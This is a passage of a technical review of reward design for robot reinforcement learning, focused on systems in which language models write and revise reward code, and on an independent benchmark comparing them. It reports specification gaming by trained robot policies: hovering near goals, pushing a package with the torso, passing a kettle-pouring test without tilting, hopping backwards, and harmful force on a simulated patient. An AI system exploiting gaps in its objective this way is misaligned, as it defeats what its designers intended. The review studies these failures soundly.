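When Faust and colleagues taught the humanoid to stand up, few agents reached standing height, about 1.4 metres. Many got stuck at 0.4, 0.6 or 0.75 metres, probably because they had learned to sit up or rise to one knee. A sparse metric would have counted all of them as equal failures, so the researchers used the height reached instead. The 2018 navigation study could use a sparse metric because many of its goals were close by and easy to reach.

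Height is an obvious measure of progress for standing up. For a task such as stacking bricks, a graded metric would have to put reaching, grasping and lifting on one scale, so the designer would again have to decide how much a grasp counts.

HEPO worked even on tasks where the sparse reward alone did poorly, because the hand-written heuristic reward led the arm to enough successes for the comparison to begin. The heuristic reward can therefore be flawed, as long as it leads to some successes.

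The comparison is also noisy when successes are rare. AutoRL scores each policy on 50 attempts. A policy that succeeds 1% of the time would score 0 in about 61% of tests, and one that succeeds 2% of the time would score 0 in about 36%, so the scores would often not show that the second is twice as good.

These methods also have settings that someone must choose. Hu and colleagues had to choose the size of the weight network, its learning rate and the allowed range of weights, which was unlimited for cart-pole and −1 to 1 for the simulated bodies. Wang and colleagues updated their teacher after 10 episodes in one task and after 2 in the other. HEPO removes the weight that balances the two rewards but adds a step size for α. Bahrpeyma lists the relationship between how fast a reward adapts and how stable the learner remains as an unresolved problem. If the weights change too slowly, the learner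 spends its training on a bad reward, but if they change too fast, it has to keep adjusting to a new one.

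## Developers' own experiments: language models that write reward code

AutoRL could adjust how much a walking robot's speed counted in the reward, but a person first had to decide that speed belonged there. A large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text and code, can choose the terms as well as the numbers. Since 2023, several research teams have used such models to automate trial-and-error reward design. Most of their systems repeat the same steps:

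1. The language model receives a description of the task in words, along with the parts of the simulator's code that define what a reward can use, such as joint angles and object positions.
2. It writes several reward functions as short programs.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on each of them.
4. The system measures the policies and sends the results back to the language model as text.
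5. The language model revises the best reward, and training starts again.

The language model writes the reward function as ordinary code and never controls the robot. A person can read the code, and a simulator can run it a billion times in one search. Other systems have a vision-language model output the reward values directly, but Lee and colleagues note that this takes a lot of computation when many simulations run in parallel.

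### One draft, checked for errors

Perez, Proux and colleagues (2023) described an early system in *LARG², Language-based Automatic Reward and Goal Generation*. A language model wrote part of the reward for nine simulated pick-and-place tasks. A person had already written the part that all the tasks shared, which included a bonus for lifting. If the generated program crashed, the system sent the error message back to the model and asked for a correction. The system did not use training results, and a program that ran without errors could still reward the wrong behaviour.

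Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Text2Reward*, had GPT-4 write complete dense rewards for 17 manipulation tasks from Meta-World and ManiSkill2, an earlier version of ManiSkill. They gave GPT-4 an instruction such as "push the chair to the marked position" and a summary of the environment that experts had written as Python classes. In some runs, they also gave it an expert's reward for a similar task. On 13 of the 17 tasks, policies trained on GPT-4's rewards roughly matched or beat those trained on the benchmark's reference reward in both final success and speed of learning. On 4 tasks, they were better on at least one of these measures.

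Stacking one cube on another was too hard to solve reliably with a single draft of the reward code, so a person watched videos of the trained policy and described its faults in plain language, without seeing the code. Two rounds of this feedback raised success from 0 to almost 100% when GPT-4 had started with an example reward, but helped less when it had not. The researchers gave the feedback themselves, so ordinary users might not do as well.

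### Hundreds of drafts, ranked by results

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) replaced the person's feedback with training statistics. GPT-4 writes 16 rewards at a time, PPO trains a policy on each, and Eureka keeps the reward whose policy scores best on the task metric. GPT-4 then receives that reward with a record of how the metric and each reward term changed during training. The prompt also gives general advice on reading the record, such as to rewrite the whole function if success stays near zero, and to rescale, rewrite or drop a term whose value barely changes. Each search lasts five rounds, and Ma and colleagues ran five separate searches for each task.

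When GPT-4 received only the task metric, without the record of individual reward terms, the average score on one set of tasks fell by 28.6%. Revising rewards also worked better than writing more first drafts, since two rounds of 16 rewards beat a single round of 32.

The paper shows how one reward changed for a robot hand that turns an object. In simplified notation, the first draft and a later version are

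$$R_{\text{first}} = e^{-20\rho} + d, \qquad R_{\text{later}} = 0.5\,e^{-30\rho} + 0.3\,e^{-10d} - 0.2\,p$$

Here ρ measures how far the object is from its target orientation, and *d* is the distance between the fingertips and the object. The first draft gave the distance term the wrong sign, so it rewarded the hand for keeping its fingers away from the object. The later version corrects this. Two of the twelve students who wrote cabinet-opening rewards made the same kind of mistake.

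The new term *p* is meant to penalise fast spinning, but it penalises speeds just above 0.5 the most and faster spinning less. It is 0 up to a speed ω of 0.5 and e^(−5(ω−0.5)) above that, so the reward loses 0.12 at a speed of 0.6 but only about 0.001 at 1.5. A person reading the code could find the error, but the search did not filter it out because it compares whole rewards by the policies they produce and does not check whether each term makes sense.

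Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks. Nine came from Isaac Gym and included walking robots, a drone and an arm that opens a cabinet. The other 20 were manipulation tasks for a pair of robot hands. According to the abstract, Eureka outperformed human experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. In the results section, Eureka matched or exceeded the human-written reward on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and 15 of the 20 two-handed ones. That is 24 of 29, also 83%, so the abstract's figure appears to count ties as wins.

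In a further experiment, the researchers gave Eureka the benchmark's own reward as its first draft. Eureka improved on that reward in every task they tried, even when the reward was poor. They suggest that designers usually know which quantities matter but are less skilled at building a reward from them. This would be consistent with designer bias, but the experiment cannot distinguish systematic error from incomplete tuning.

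These tests all took place in simulation. DrEureka, a 2024 follow-up, deals with transferring trained policies to physical robots. Lee and colleagues credit it with showing that asking for safe behaviour in the prompt makes the resulting rewards harder to exploit. Xie and colleagues had already run two of their simulation-trained policies on a physical Franka arm, which picked up a cube and stacked one cube on another. They present these runs as images and videos, which show that transfer is possible but not how reliable it is.

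### How strong was the human baseline?

*Text2Reward* and *Eureka* both used the benchmarks' reference rewards as the human baseline, and no one wrote or retuned a reward for the comparison. The training settings favoured the reference rewards. *Text2Reward* used settings chosen to give those rewards their best results, and *Eureka* kept the settings that the benchmarks' developers had tuned for those rewards.

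The amount of search favoured the language model. Eureka tried up to 400 rewards per task and kept the one with the highest task metric, whereas a benchmark's developers may have stopped tuning once their reward worked well enough. Reference rewards also vary in quality, and some lead to policies that rarely succeed. Beating a reference reward therefore does not always mean beating a skilled designer with the same number of attempts.

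Ma and colleagues retrained each chosen reward five times, which guards against picking one because of a single lucky run. But they used the same algorithm and settings to choose each reward and to test it, so the comparison would not reveal the kind of reward overfitting that Booth and colleagues studied.

### Using video to find what went wrong

Eureka's feedback consists entirely of numbers. If a robot is supposed to push a package to a target but throws it there, the task metric still records a success. Lee and colleagues designed the Reward Design Agent to catch such cases by adding a vision-language model to the loop.

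Their system first divides the instruction into subtasks, about five for a simple task and ten for a long one. GPT-5 then writes four or eight rewards, each a weighted sum of terms based on the subtasks. After training, the system records three episodes per policy. GPT-5 receives images from each episode and the values of the reward terms, scores every subtask 0, 0.5 or 1, and explains each score. The reward with the highest average score goes into the next round. GPT-5 may reword one subtask that contributed to the unwanted behaviour, then changes the reward to correct the fault. The search lasts five rounds.

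In one task, a simulated humanoid must walk to a package, stand behind it, place both hands on it and push it to a target. In an early round, the robot pushed the package by leaning its torso against it. GPT-5 scored the hand-contact subtask 0.5 because contact was weak and uneven, and it attributed the problem to rewards for moving the package that outweighed the reward for using both hands.

The revision reworded the subtask to require continuous contact with both hands. It also changed the reward for forward motion to

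$$R_{\text{forward}} = f \times \min(c_{\text{left}},\, c_{\text{right}})$$

where *f* increases with the package's speed towards the target, and each *c* runs from 0 to 1 according to how well that hand is placed. Suppose *f* is 0.3, the left hand scores 0.5 and the right hand 0.1. The robot now receives 0.03 for moving the package, and it would receive nothing if either hand scored 0. The revision multiplied the reward for getting the package closer to the target by the same minimum and gave hand contact more weight.

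In an early round, the robot already delivered the package every time, but its alignment score, which measures how well its behaviour matches the instruction, was 0.30. Further revisions raised the score to 0.68. Eureka's policy scored 0.28 on this task, and the policy trained on the reference reward scored 0.08.

The system also found a hovering problem like the one in the formal analysis. An arm had to plug a charger into a socket, but it held the charger in front of the opening until time ran out. GPT-5 attributed this to a distance reward that hardly increased as the charger neared the socket. In the paper's example reward, that term is 2e^(−*d*/0.05), with the distance *d* in metres. Moving from 10 millimetres away to 5, the success limit, adds only 0.17 per step. The revision added a term that rises by about 0.48 over the same distance if the charger is correctly aligned.

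### Results on 16 tasks

Lee and colleagues compared their system with a version of Eureka that they re-ran with GPT-5 and the same amount of training. They used 12 tabletop tasks from ManiSkill and 4 tasks from HumanoidBench, in which a simulated humanoid moves objects, goes through a door or shoots a basketball. GPT-4.1 rated how well each policy's behaviour matched the instruction, based on five videos per policy. They measured success with each task's own test.

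| Source of the reward | Tabletop alignment | Tabletop success | Humanoid alignment | Humanoid success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Design Agent | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Eureka, re-run | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | Slightly above 0.42 |
| Reference reward | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

On the tabletop tasks, both automatic methods clearly outperformed the reference rewards. The two methods' success rates differ only slightly, and the charger task could account for the whole difference. Only the Reward Design Agent solved that task, and one task out of 12 can change the average by up to 8 points. On the humanoid tasks, the agent's advantage is in how the robot behaves, not how often it succeeds. In the journal version, Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the agent has lower success than Eureka on some tasks and say that their main claim is about alignment.

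Video analysis appears to have produced most of the gain in an experiment on the charger and package tasks. Averaged over both tasks, Eureka had an alignment of 0.31 and a success rate of 0.50. Letting each round continue from the best earlier policy raised these only to 0.35 and 0.55. Adding video analysis raised them to 0.82 and 0.83. The full system, which also divides the task into subtasks, reached 0.84 and 1.0.

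The low alignment of the humanoid reference rewards is partly a result of how the test was set up. HumanoidBench has no written task descriptions, so Lee and colleagues wrote the instructions themselves and specified, for example, that the robot should push with both hands. The people who designed the reference rewards never saw these instructions. The 8% success rate is better evidence that their rewards were poor, since it comes from the benchmark's own criterion. (The paper is inconsistent about the package example, where the text says that the human-designed reward fails to complete the delivery and a caption says that it succeeds.)

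The method also has trouble when rewards for different stages conflict. In the basketball task, rewards for catching the ball discouraged the robot from trying to throw it, and the revisions did not fix this.

### Searching a tree or keeping the useful parts

Eureka builds each round on the best reward from the previous one, so it may abandon a reward that scores badly at first but could become good after two more changes. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, keep every reward in a tree, where each branch is a series of revisions. The system chooses which reward to revise by following the branches with the highest priority:

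$$\text{priority} = \hat Q + \lambda\left(\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(N_{\text{parent}}+1)}{N}} + v\right)$$

*Q̂* reflects the scores found so far in that branch, on a scale from 0 to 1. *N* counts the visits to the branch, so the square root favours branches the search has tried less often. The last term, *v*, comes from the language model's estimate of how likely the reward is to produce an expert-level policy. This estimate helps when every early policy scores zero and the task metric cannot rank the rewards. The weight λ shrinks during the search, so actual results gradually matter more.

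The language model then changes the reward in one of five ways. It can alter the reward's terms, adjust their weights, borrow terms from a high-scoring reward elsewhere in the tree, extend what worked along the current branch, or write a deliberately different reward.

When a language model rewrites a whole reward, it can lose a term that was working. To avoid this, the system in *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stores individual terms in a shared pool and builds each reward as a weighted sum of terms from it. A term's weight depends partly on the language model's judgement and partly on how closely the term's value rose and fell with the task metric during training. If every new version performs clearly worse than the best so far, the system returns to the previous pool.

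That correlation can be high even for a term that did nothing useful. As an arm gets better at placing cubes, any term that measures the distance from cube to marker will improve along with the success rate, whether or not it helped the arm learn. To find out whether the term helped, someone would have to train a policy without it.

Gao and colleagues, who developed RF-Agent, and Liu and colleagues, who developed MLREF, each used 17 tasks from the same two benchmarks as *Eureka* and reported that their own method had the best average. Gao and colleagues found that RF-Agent beat Eureka on both sets of tasks. When Liu and colleagues re-ran RF-Agent and Eureka on ten two-handed tasks, Eureka averaged 0.664 and RF-Agent 0.651. MLREF averaged 0.708 but had the best result on only 2 of the 10 tasks. The two teams' comparisons of RF-Agent and Eureka do not directly contradict each other, because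 Liu and colleagues used a different language model and about 80 rewards per search, whereas Gao and colleagues allowed 512 on the two-handed tasks.

On the other seven tasks, Liu and colleagues report a 25.2% lead for MLREF under the heading of locomotion. The scores are normalised so that 0 is the performance of the sparse reward and 1 that of the human reward:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{method}-\text{sparse}}{\text{human}-\text{sparse}}$$

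On one of the seven tasks, opening a cabinet with a robot arm, the success rate was only 4% with the sparse reward and 11% with the human one, so every further 7 percentage points adds a full point to the score. MLREF's 99.7% success rate gives it a score of almost 14 on this task, while its scores on the other six range from about 1 to 2.5. Without the cabinet task, Eureka has the highest average and MLREF comes second.

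| Method, as run by Liu and colleagues | Average over seven tasks | Average without the cabinet task |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 2.14 | 1.64 |
| RF-Agent | 2.63 | 1.49 |
| MLREF | 3.29 | 1.56 |

MLREF's result on the cabinet task is an achievement, since Eureka reached 40% and RF-Agent 70%, but it does not show a general advantage on the other tasks. Developers' rankings of their own and rival methods are weak evidence until independent researchers compare the methods under equal conditions.

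The choice of language model can matter as much as the search method. On three tasks, replacing DeepSeek-V4-Flash with the older GPT-4o reduced MLREF's performance to 41% of its original level on average. Results from 2023 may therefore understate what the same loop can achieve with a current model.

### What a finished reward costs

Writing the reward code takes little compute compared with testing it. The table shows how many policies had to be trained to find one reward, excluding the final evaluation.

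| System | Size of the search | Policies trained |
|---|---|---|
| Text2Reward | One draft | 1, plus 1 per round of human feedback |
| Reward Design Agent, tabletop | 5 rounds of 4 rewards | 20 |
| Reward Design Agent, humanoid | 5 rounds of 8 rewards | 40 |
| RF-Agent, Isaac Gym | One tree | 80 |
| MLREF | 3 searches, 9 rounds of 3 rewards | 81 |
| Eureka | 5 searches, 5 rounds of 16 rewards | 400 |
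| RF-Agent, two-handed tasks | One tree | 512 |

The Reward Design Agent needs 20 to 40 hours on one graphics processor for a tabletop task and 240 to 360 hours for a humanoid task. Trying more rewards per round raised average success on the charger and package tasks from 0.20 with one reward to 0.51 with two and 1.0 with eight. Gao and colleagues say their method does not reduce the need for repeated training.

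These searches save the designer from writing code, choosing weights, reading training curves and deciding what to change next. The experiments compare only the trained policies, so they do not show how much time a designer would save. Running Eureka saves labour for a designer who would have tried ten rewards before finding a good one, but it uses far more computation.

Someone still has to build the simulator, choose the learning algorithm and describe the task. Even official descriptions can be wrong. Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 the benchmark's own description of the DoorCloseOutward task, which says to open a closed door. But the success test requires a small door-handle distance, which presumably means that the door is shut. An automatic search can recover from a misleading description because the test results contradict it, but a language model that writes only one draft has no test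 results to correct it.

The success test also needs careful design, because an automatic search will exploit its gaps. In a two-handed task from the same benchmark, the robot has to pour water from a kettle into a bucket. The test checks only that the kettle's spout is within 5 centimetres of the bucket, so a robot that holds the kettle there without tilting it will pass. Liu and colleagues report 100% success for RF-Agent on this task, but that does not show that any water reached the bucket.

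### When a model also gives the score

*ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) lets a user describe a way of moving that has no obvious success test, such as making a four-legged robot trot. A vision-language model comments on the trained policy's behaviour, and the system stores these comments in a tree with the reward and the training results. One language model then proposes a change, another criticises it, and a third selects which earlier reward to revise and how. The seven tasks involve walking, running and hopping, but no manipulation.

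A panel of three other models rated the final behaviours from 1 to 5. ROOT averaged 4.14, against 3.56 for the best of five earlier methods. Human raters compared videos on three of the tasks and, when they had a preference, chose ROOT's behaviour 51% to 63% of the time. The low end of that range is close to an even split, so the human ratings support a smaller advantage than the models' scores do.

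The study also measured movement directly from the simulator. For trotting and for pacing, a gait in which the legs on the same side move together, it multiplied scores for staying upright, keeping the right speed, placing the feet correctly and moving smoothly. One rival policy scored 0% for trotting, yet the panel gave it 3.94 out of 5. The rival method with the highest average panel rating scored 10% for trotting and 14% for pacing, although the panel rated it above 4 for both. One serious fault can bring the multiplied score close to zero, and the panel rated only posture and limb coordination. Even so, a high rating from these models did not guarantee that the robot was moving as requested.

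The same doubt applies to the Reward Design Agent's advantage in alignment, which was measured only by GPT-4.1's ratings. To reduce bias, Lee and colleagues chose a different model from the one that wrote the rewards, but both come from OpenAI and might overlook the same faults. GPT-4.1 rated each video four times, which reduces random variation but does not correct errors the model makes every time.

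The scale is also unclear. Lee and colleagues write that they divided each 1-to-5 rating by 5, which would make 0.2 the lowest possible score, but they report 0.08 for the reference reward on the package task. The ranking of the methods may still be correct, and people can see the difference between throwing a package and pushing it. Ratings from people who did not know which method had trained each robot would give a better estimate of the size of the advantage.

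## An independent comparison: does automated design do what was meant?

Developers have evaluated their own reward-writing systems on different tasks, with different language models and different amounts of training. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, from the University of Edinburgh, Anthropic and Anthropic's fellows programme, compares several of these systems under the same conditions. It introduces a benchmark called BIRD, which represents 14 published methods as settings of one program. A short file specifies how each method writes candidate rewards, screens them, trains and scores policies, and chooses what to revise. Methods that make the same choice at a step run the same code for it. For example, Eureka and the Reward Design Agent get their scores from different places, but both keep the highest-scoring reward, so they share the ranking code.

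### Six methods with the same training budget

The researchers ran six of the methods on 21 simulated tasks. Ten were manipulation tasks from Meta-World, five were MuJoCo tasks such as hopping and swimming, and two were walking and crawling from HumanoidBench. The other four came from Assistax, in which a robot arm helps a person with activities such as eating or scratching an itch. Each search tried eight rewards in each of five rounds, training 40 policies in total. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards, and within each set of tasks every method used the same learning algorithm.

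Besides Eureka, RF-Agent and the Reward Design Agent, the comparison included R*, CARD and REvolve. R* moves terms from one reward into another and refits the numerical parameters. CARD writes one reward per round and, before training on it, checks that it ranks stored successes above stored failures. *REvolve* (2024) keeps several separate populations of rewards, called islands. A language model alters one reward or combines two, and the result joins an island only if it scores at least as well as that island's average.

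REvolve's original scores come from people who compare videos of the trained policies. BIRD instead scored the policies automatically, using the success rate on Meta-World and the return under the reference reward elsewhere. The comparison therefore tests REvolve's search method but not its use of human feedback.

REvolve was the strongest of the six methods on every set of tasks except HumanoidBench, where the Reward Design Agent did better. This supports the REvolve developers' claim that their search works better than keeping only the best reward, as Eureka does. Among the other five methods, no difference was both consistent and larger than the uncertainty. CARD did worse than the rest, but it trained only 4 policies per search, and the gap was smaller than the researchers expected for a method that used a tenth of the simulation.

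### Thirty design choices, one at a time

To find out which parts of these methods matter, the researchers switched on 30 design choices one at a time in Eureka, the Reward Design Agent and CARD, wherever each choice applied. They used nine tasks and five runs per condition. Only four choices clearly helped:

- evaluating the policy from the point in training where it earned the most under its own reward, which may not be the end
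- giving the language model a summary of the results
- scoring rewards by task success
- letting the language model see the last four turns of its work.

With 30 intervals at the 95% level, chance alone would produce slightly less than one false benefit on average, so it probably doesn't explain all four. Most of the other results are inconclusive, which doesn't mean those choices have no effect. Nine tasks is a small sample, and the effects varied a lot between them.

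Some of the design choices that had inconclusive results here had looked important in their developers' own tests. Eureka, for example, had done much worse without its record of individual reward terms, but feedback on individual terms brought no clear benefit in this comparison. Searching with islands didn't clearly help the other methods either, so the test does not explain why REvolve outperformed them.

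### A recipe found in 24 attempts

The researchers next tried to beat the published methods by combining simple choices. They started from the Reward Design Agent and tested 24 configurations on the four Meta-World tasks that existing methods had not solved. The last configuration, ERA-U, had a success rate on these tasks 21 percentage points higher than the Reward Design Agent's (95% interval 11 to 32).

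ERA-U makes five additions. The language model describes its idea before writing the code, and the search keeps each policy's best checkpoint. The visual judge gives finer scores and receives state values as well as images. A new reward replaces the current one only if it scores higher. ERA-S is identical except that it ranks rewards by the automatic score that BIRD supplied to REvolve, instead of the visual judge's scores.

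The researchers ranked the methods overall by comparing every run of one method with every run of another on the same task and counting the higher score as a win. ERA-S came first and ERA-U second, even without the seven tasks the researchers had used during development. ERA-S ranked clearly above REvolve, and ERA-U clearly above the Reward Design Agent. The order of ERA-U and REvolve is less certain, because the researchers also write that ERA-U ranks above every method with access to the automatic score except REvolve.

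The comparison is not independent for these two methods, because their developers ran it. The 21-point gain is probably an overestimate, since they stopped the search once a configuration did well on those four tasks. The configuration just before the final one in that line of attempts had beaten the Reward Design Agent by only 1 point. The final step simultaneously kept the best checkpoint, no longer ended training early, and used the full 40 policies, so the result does not show which change mattered. The results on tasks not used in development are better evidence that the recipe works.

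### What the later rounds change

Scores improved less with each round. The researchers think this is because most generated rewards are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the weights. In one Eureka search on a button-pressing task, the eight rewards in the first round led to success rates from 0% to 89%. The language model then revised the best one, which already had terms for reaching the button, pressing it and staying centred. Anca and colleagues did similar tuning by hand when they looked for a balance between distance penalties and bonuses for stacking boxes.

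If this explanation is right, revising should matter most when no first draft solves the task. A test with Eureka on the ten Meta-World tasks fits that prediction. The researchers divided 16 rewards into rounds in different ways, from one round of 16 to 16 rounds of one. The division made little difference on seven tasks. On the other three tasks (opening a drawer, inserting a peg, and picking and placing an object), a single round without feedback did worst.

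They also measured how far each round's best reward was from the benchmark's reference reward, using a distance called EPIC:

$$D=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

Here ρ is the correlation between the two rewards over a sample of steps, after a correction that removes any potential-based shaping. Identical rewards have a distance of 0 and unrelated ones about 0.7. On Meta-World, rewards from Eureka, the Reward Design Agent and CARD were about 0.2 from the reference reward, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.92. With further rounds, the distance fell significantly in only 1 of 40 combinations of method and task, and it rose in 10. A smaller distance did not predict a better policy.

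Ma and colleagues had reported nearly the opposite for Eureka, whose rewards mostly correlated weakly with human-written ones and sometimes went against human intuition. The two studies used different tasks, language models and ways of comparing rewards. Meta-World's rewards have also been public for years, so Claude may have seen them in training. The similarity therefore does not show that a language model would produce human-like rewards on its own.

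### Did the policies do what people wanted?

Two of the BIRD authors rated 257 clips of trained policies on two five-point scales, one for whether the robot achieved the task (completion) and one for whether it did so in the way the rater expected (naturalness). They did not know which method had produced each clip, but they knew the purpose of the study. On the clips both had rated, their completion ratings agreed well (a rank correlation of 0.83) and their naturalness ratings less well (0.54).

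| Tasks | Clips | Average benchmark score | Average completion rating | Rank correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.60 to 0.89 |
| MuJoCo | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.38 to 0.72 |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.00 to 0.76 |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.04 to 0.47 |

The low correlations for Assistax and HumanoidBench have different causes. On Assistax, the raters were more generous than the benchmark. They saw an arm reach a person and hold a plausible pose, but often couldn't tell from the camera's distance whether the tool was touching the right place. On HumanoidBench, they were harsher, because the reference reward paid for movement that they did not regard as walking or crawling. (Almost all their ratings there were low, which leaves little variation to correlate with anything.)

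Of the 73 naturalness ratings for HumanoidBench, 70 were zero. Nine of the 67 policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward's success threshold, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Because strange movement can be an accident of training, the researchers also wrote two policies by hand. One hopped while facing backwards, the other rocked in place, and both earned comparable reward. The walking reward multiplies terms for upright posture, a speed near 1 metre per second and low effort. None of them requires the robot to face forwards or put one foot in front of the other.

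These two tasks involve no manipulation, but one of the Assistax policies had a more serious fault. It scored well on the reference reward for scratching an itch, but at one point it pressed on the simulated patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. It did poorly on a separate Assistax reward that represents the patient's preferences, so checking that reward could have exposed the problem.

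Two raters cannot represent people in general, and they were judging policies from their own study, including some that their own methods had produced. A larger panel would probably agree with them about the humanoids, since few people would call flailing or backward hopping a natural walk. The naturalness ratings for manipulation are less certain, because the raters were highly confident in only 60% of them on Meta-World and 47% on Assistax.

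### Why visual feedback looked better in its developers' tests

Lee and colleagues concluded that visual feedback lets the Reward Design Agent detect and correct rewards that produce unwanted behaviour. In BIRD, the agent's results on Assistax and HumanoidBench were inconsistent, and no method, including ERA-U, reliably produced behaviour that was both successful and natural on those tasks.

The tests had different requirements, and a judge can only hold a robot to requirements it knows about. Lee and colleagues' instructions described how the humanoid should act, such as keeping contact with the package, so a robot that throws the package clearly violates them. BIRD's humanoids had to walk and crawl, and its researchers note that task descriptions usually don't say how to do the task.

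Many of BIRD's tasks also depend on quantities that are hard to see in a video, such as the force of a tool pressing on an arm. In Lee and colleagues' own tests, the judge also saw the values of the reward terms. The BIRD researchers recommend giving a judge such information whenever success depends on quantities like speed or force.

Lee and colleagues' main result also rests on a different measure of success, GPT-4.1's alignment ratings, whereas BIRD's comparison used scores computed from the simulation. Lee and colleagues trained each humanoid policy for 10 million steps, compared with 1 million in BIRD. The results are therefore compatible. Visual feedback probably helps with faults that are visible on camera and violate the instruction, but BIRD gives little reason to expect it to help with other faults.

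The judge may also become less useful as policies improve. On high-scoring policies, Claude's completion ratings differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters. Benchmark scores can be too generous, so Claude may have been right in some of the cases where it differed.

### Do language models repeat human mistakes?

No study appears to have had people and language models write reward functions for the same tasks and counted each kind of mistake. Several experiments offer partial evidence, much of it from outside robot manipulation.

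The clearest parallel is in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, where an agent in a small grid had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One reward written by a language model gave 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent walked in circles, succeeding about 5% of the time. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99, an endless run of such steps is worth up to 2, while reaching the goal is worth at most 1. Randløv and Alstrøm made the same mistake with their bicycle reward, as did most of the people who trained the virtual dog. The paper lists this "reward flooding" as one of two recurring faults but does not report how often it occurs.

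Both the researchers and the language model also added shaping where it did harm. In a grid with four rooms, agents succeeded 27% of the time with no shaping, compared with 18% with the human-written reward and 20% with the language model's first draft. Most participants in Booth and colleagues' study similarly added guidance their task did not need.

*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) informally analysed 200 generated rewards and found that terms for staying near the centre of the track were among the ten most common kinds. Knox and colleagues had attributed a car's failure to take the faster racing line to the same kind of term in a human-written reward. The analysis does not show whether the term slowed the cars in Gran Turismo.

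Turcato, Iovino and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Autonomous Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Robotic Manipulation with Large Language Models*, tested a remedy for rewards that pay too much for partial progress. GPT-4 wrote the terms for intermediate steps, and a fixed formula set the reward for success:

$$R_{\text{success}} = 10\,T\,\max(B,\,1)$$

*T* is the maximum number of steps in an episode, and *B* is the sum of the positive rewards at the moment of success. In their episodes of 1,000 steps, success was therefore worth at least 10,000*B*. With γ = 0.99, collecting *B* at every step forever is worth only 100*B*, so hovering returns less than succeeding as long as the intermediate rewards are no higher earlier in the episode. On three simplified lifting, sliding and placing tasks, agents trained with the formula learned consistently, and much more so than agents trained on rewards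 that GPT-4 wrote without it. This would be expected if GPT-4 tended to reward partial progress too highly, but the researchers did not sort the failures by cause.

A language model can also interpret a goal correctly and still choose poor numbers for the reward. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) asked Gemini 3 to write rewards for controlling a pandemic, insulin doses and motorway traffic. They compared each reward's ranking of 500 episodes with that of a hidden reference reward, using the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. For an insulin goal that put health risks first, the coefficient was 0.16 with no description of the goal, 0.27 with a realistic description, and 0.21 with a very detailed one based on the hidden reward's code.

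The researchers then gave Gemini the same realistic description but asked it to choose between pairs of imagined outcomes. An algorithm calculated the reward weights from these choices, and the score rose to 0.85. So the description contained enough information, but much of it was lost when the model wrote the reward directly. Part of the gain may come from the reward terms, which two copies of the model had chosen in a structured discussion. The figures are rough because each condition had only three runs, and the method did worse than direct writing on one traffic goal.

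Some evidence is more encouraging. During its search for a better recipe, BIRD checked whether each candidate reward scored a competent scripted policy higher than a random one, and none of about 600 candidates failed. The check is lenient, since a reward with one reversed sign could still pass, but the result suggests that completely backwards rewards are now rare on these tasks.

### What people still decide

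*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) argues that Eureka can refine a reward but cannot define good performance. A person defines it through the task description, the reference reward or success test, and the choice of judge. Each of these can introduce the designer's bias into an automatic search, even if nobody sets a reward weight by hand.

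The prompt given to the language model often contains advice on writing rewards as well as a description of the task. Turcato and colleagues' prompt suggests a bonus for partly solving the task and says that penalties for unwanted actions should be very small compared with positive rewards. This advice may help an arm learn, but it also resembles two patterns in human-written rewards: generous rewards for progress and the light crash penalties that Knox and colleagues found in driving. Because it is in the prompt, such a belief can affect every reward the system writes, rather than just the one robot whose reward a person is tuning.

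Numbers outside the generated code also matter. Eureka originally added a fixed success bonus to whatever reward the language model wrote. *Text2Touch* (2025), a study of a robot hand that manipulates objects by touch, reports that generated rewards led to no success with the fixed bonus. They worked once the language model could scale the bonus, and a penalty for ending an episode early, to suit the rest of its reward.

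A reference reward has even more influence when the search uses it to rank candidates, as BIRD did outside Meta-World. If the person who wrote it assumed that an upright robot moving at the right speed must be walking, the search will keep rewards that make the robot hop. A better search would find such rewards sooner. BIRD predicts that the gap between scores and natural behaviour will widen as these methods improve, unless naturalness becomes part of the objective or the feedback.

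When a visual judge replaces the score, someone has to choose what the judge sees. In BIRD, Claude rated clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome, and people discovered this only by looking at the clips and rendering them again. People also found inaccurate task descriptions. The simulator already calculates the force on the patient's arm, so it would be easy to include in a reward or show to a judge, but someone has to realise beforehand that it matters.

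## Rewards learned from successes, demonstrations and video, with trials on physical robots

A simulator calculates the force on a patient's arm and the position of every cube. A physical robot has only its cameras, its joint sensors and perhaps a force sensor. ManiSkill's dense reward needs the distances from gripper to cube and from cube to marker at every step, and the reward code that language models write usually needs similar quantities. Running such code on a real table requires estimating them from images. If the estimate is off by 2 centimetres, a cube 4 centimetres from the marker can pass a test with a limit of 2.5 centimetres. For a cloth or a rubber belt, it isn't clear which position to measure.

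One solution is to train in simulation and transfer the finished policy to the robot. Another is to learn the reward from data a physical robot can record, such as images of success, demonstrations and videos. A network trained on this data replaces part or all of the hand-written formula, so the designer no longer has to decide how much reward to give for a grasp. People still supply the examples, though, and can make mistakes in them.

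### Changing the goal after a failure

Hindsight relabelling keeps the sparse reward and changes the goal afterwards. The policy receives its goal as an input, for example a target position for a puck. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017) gives the reward as

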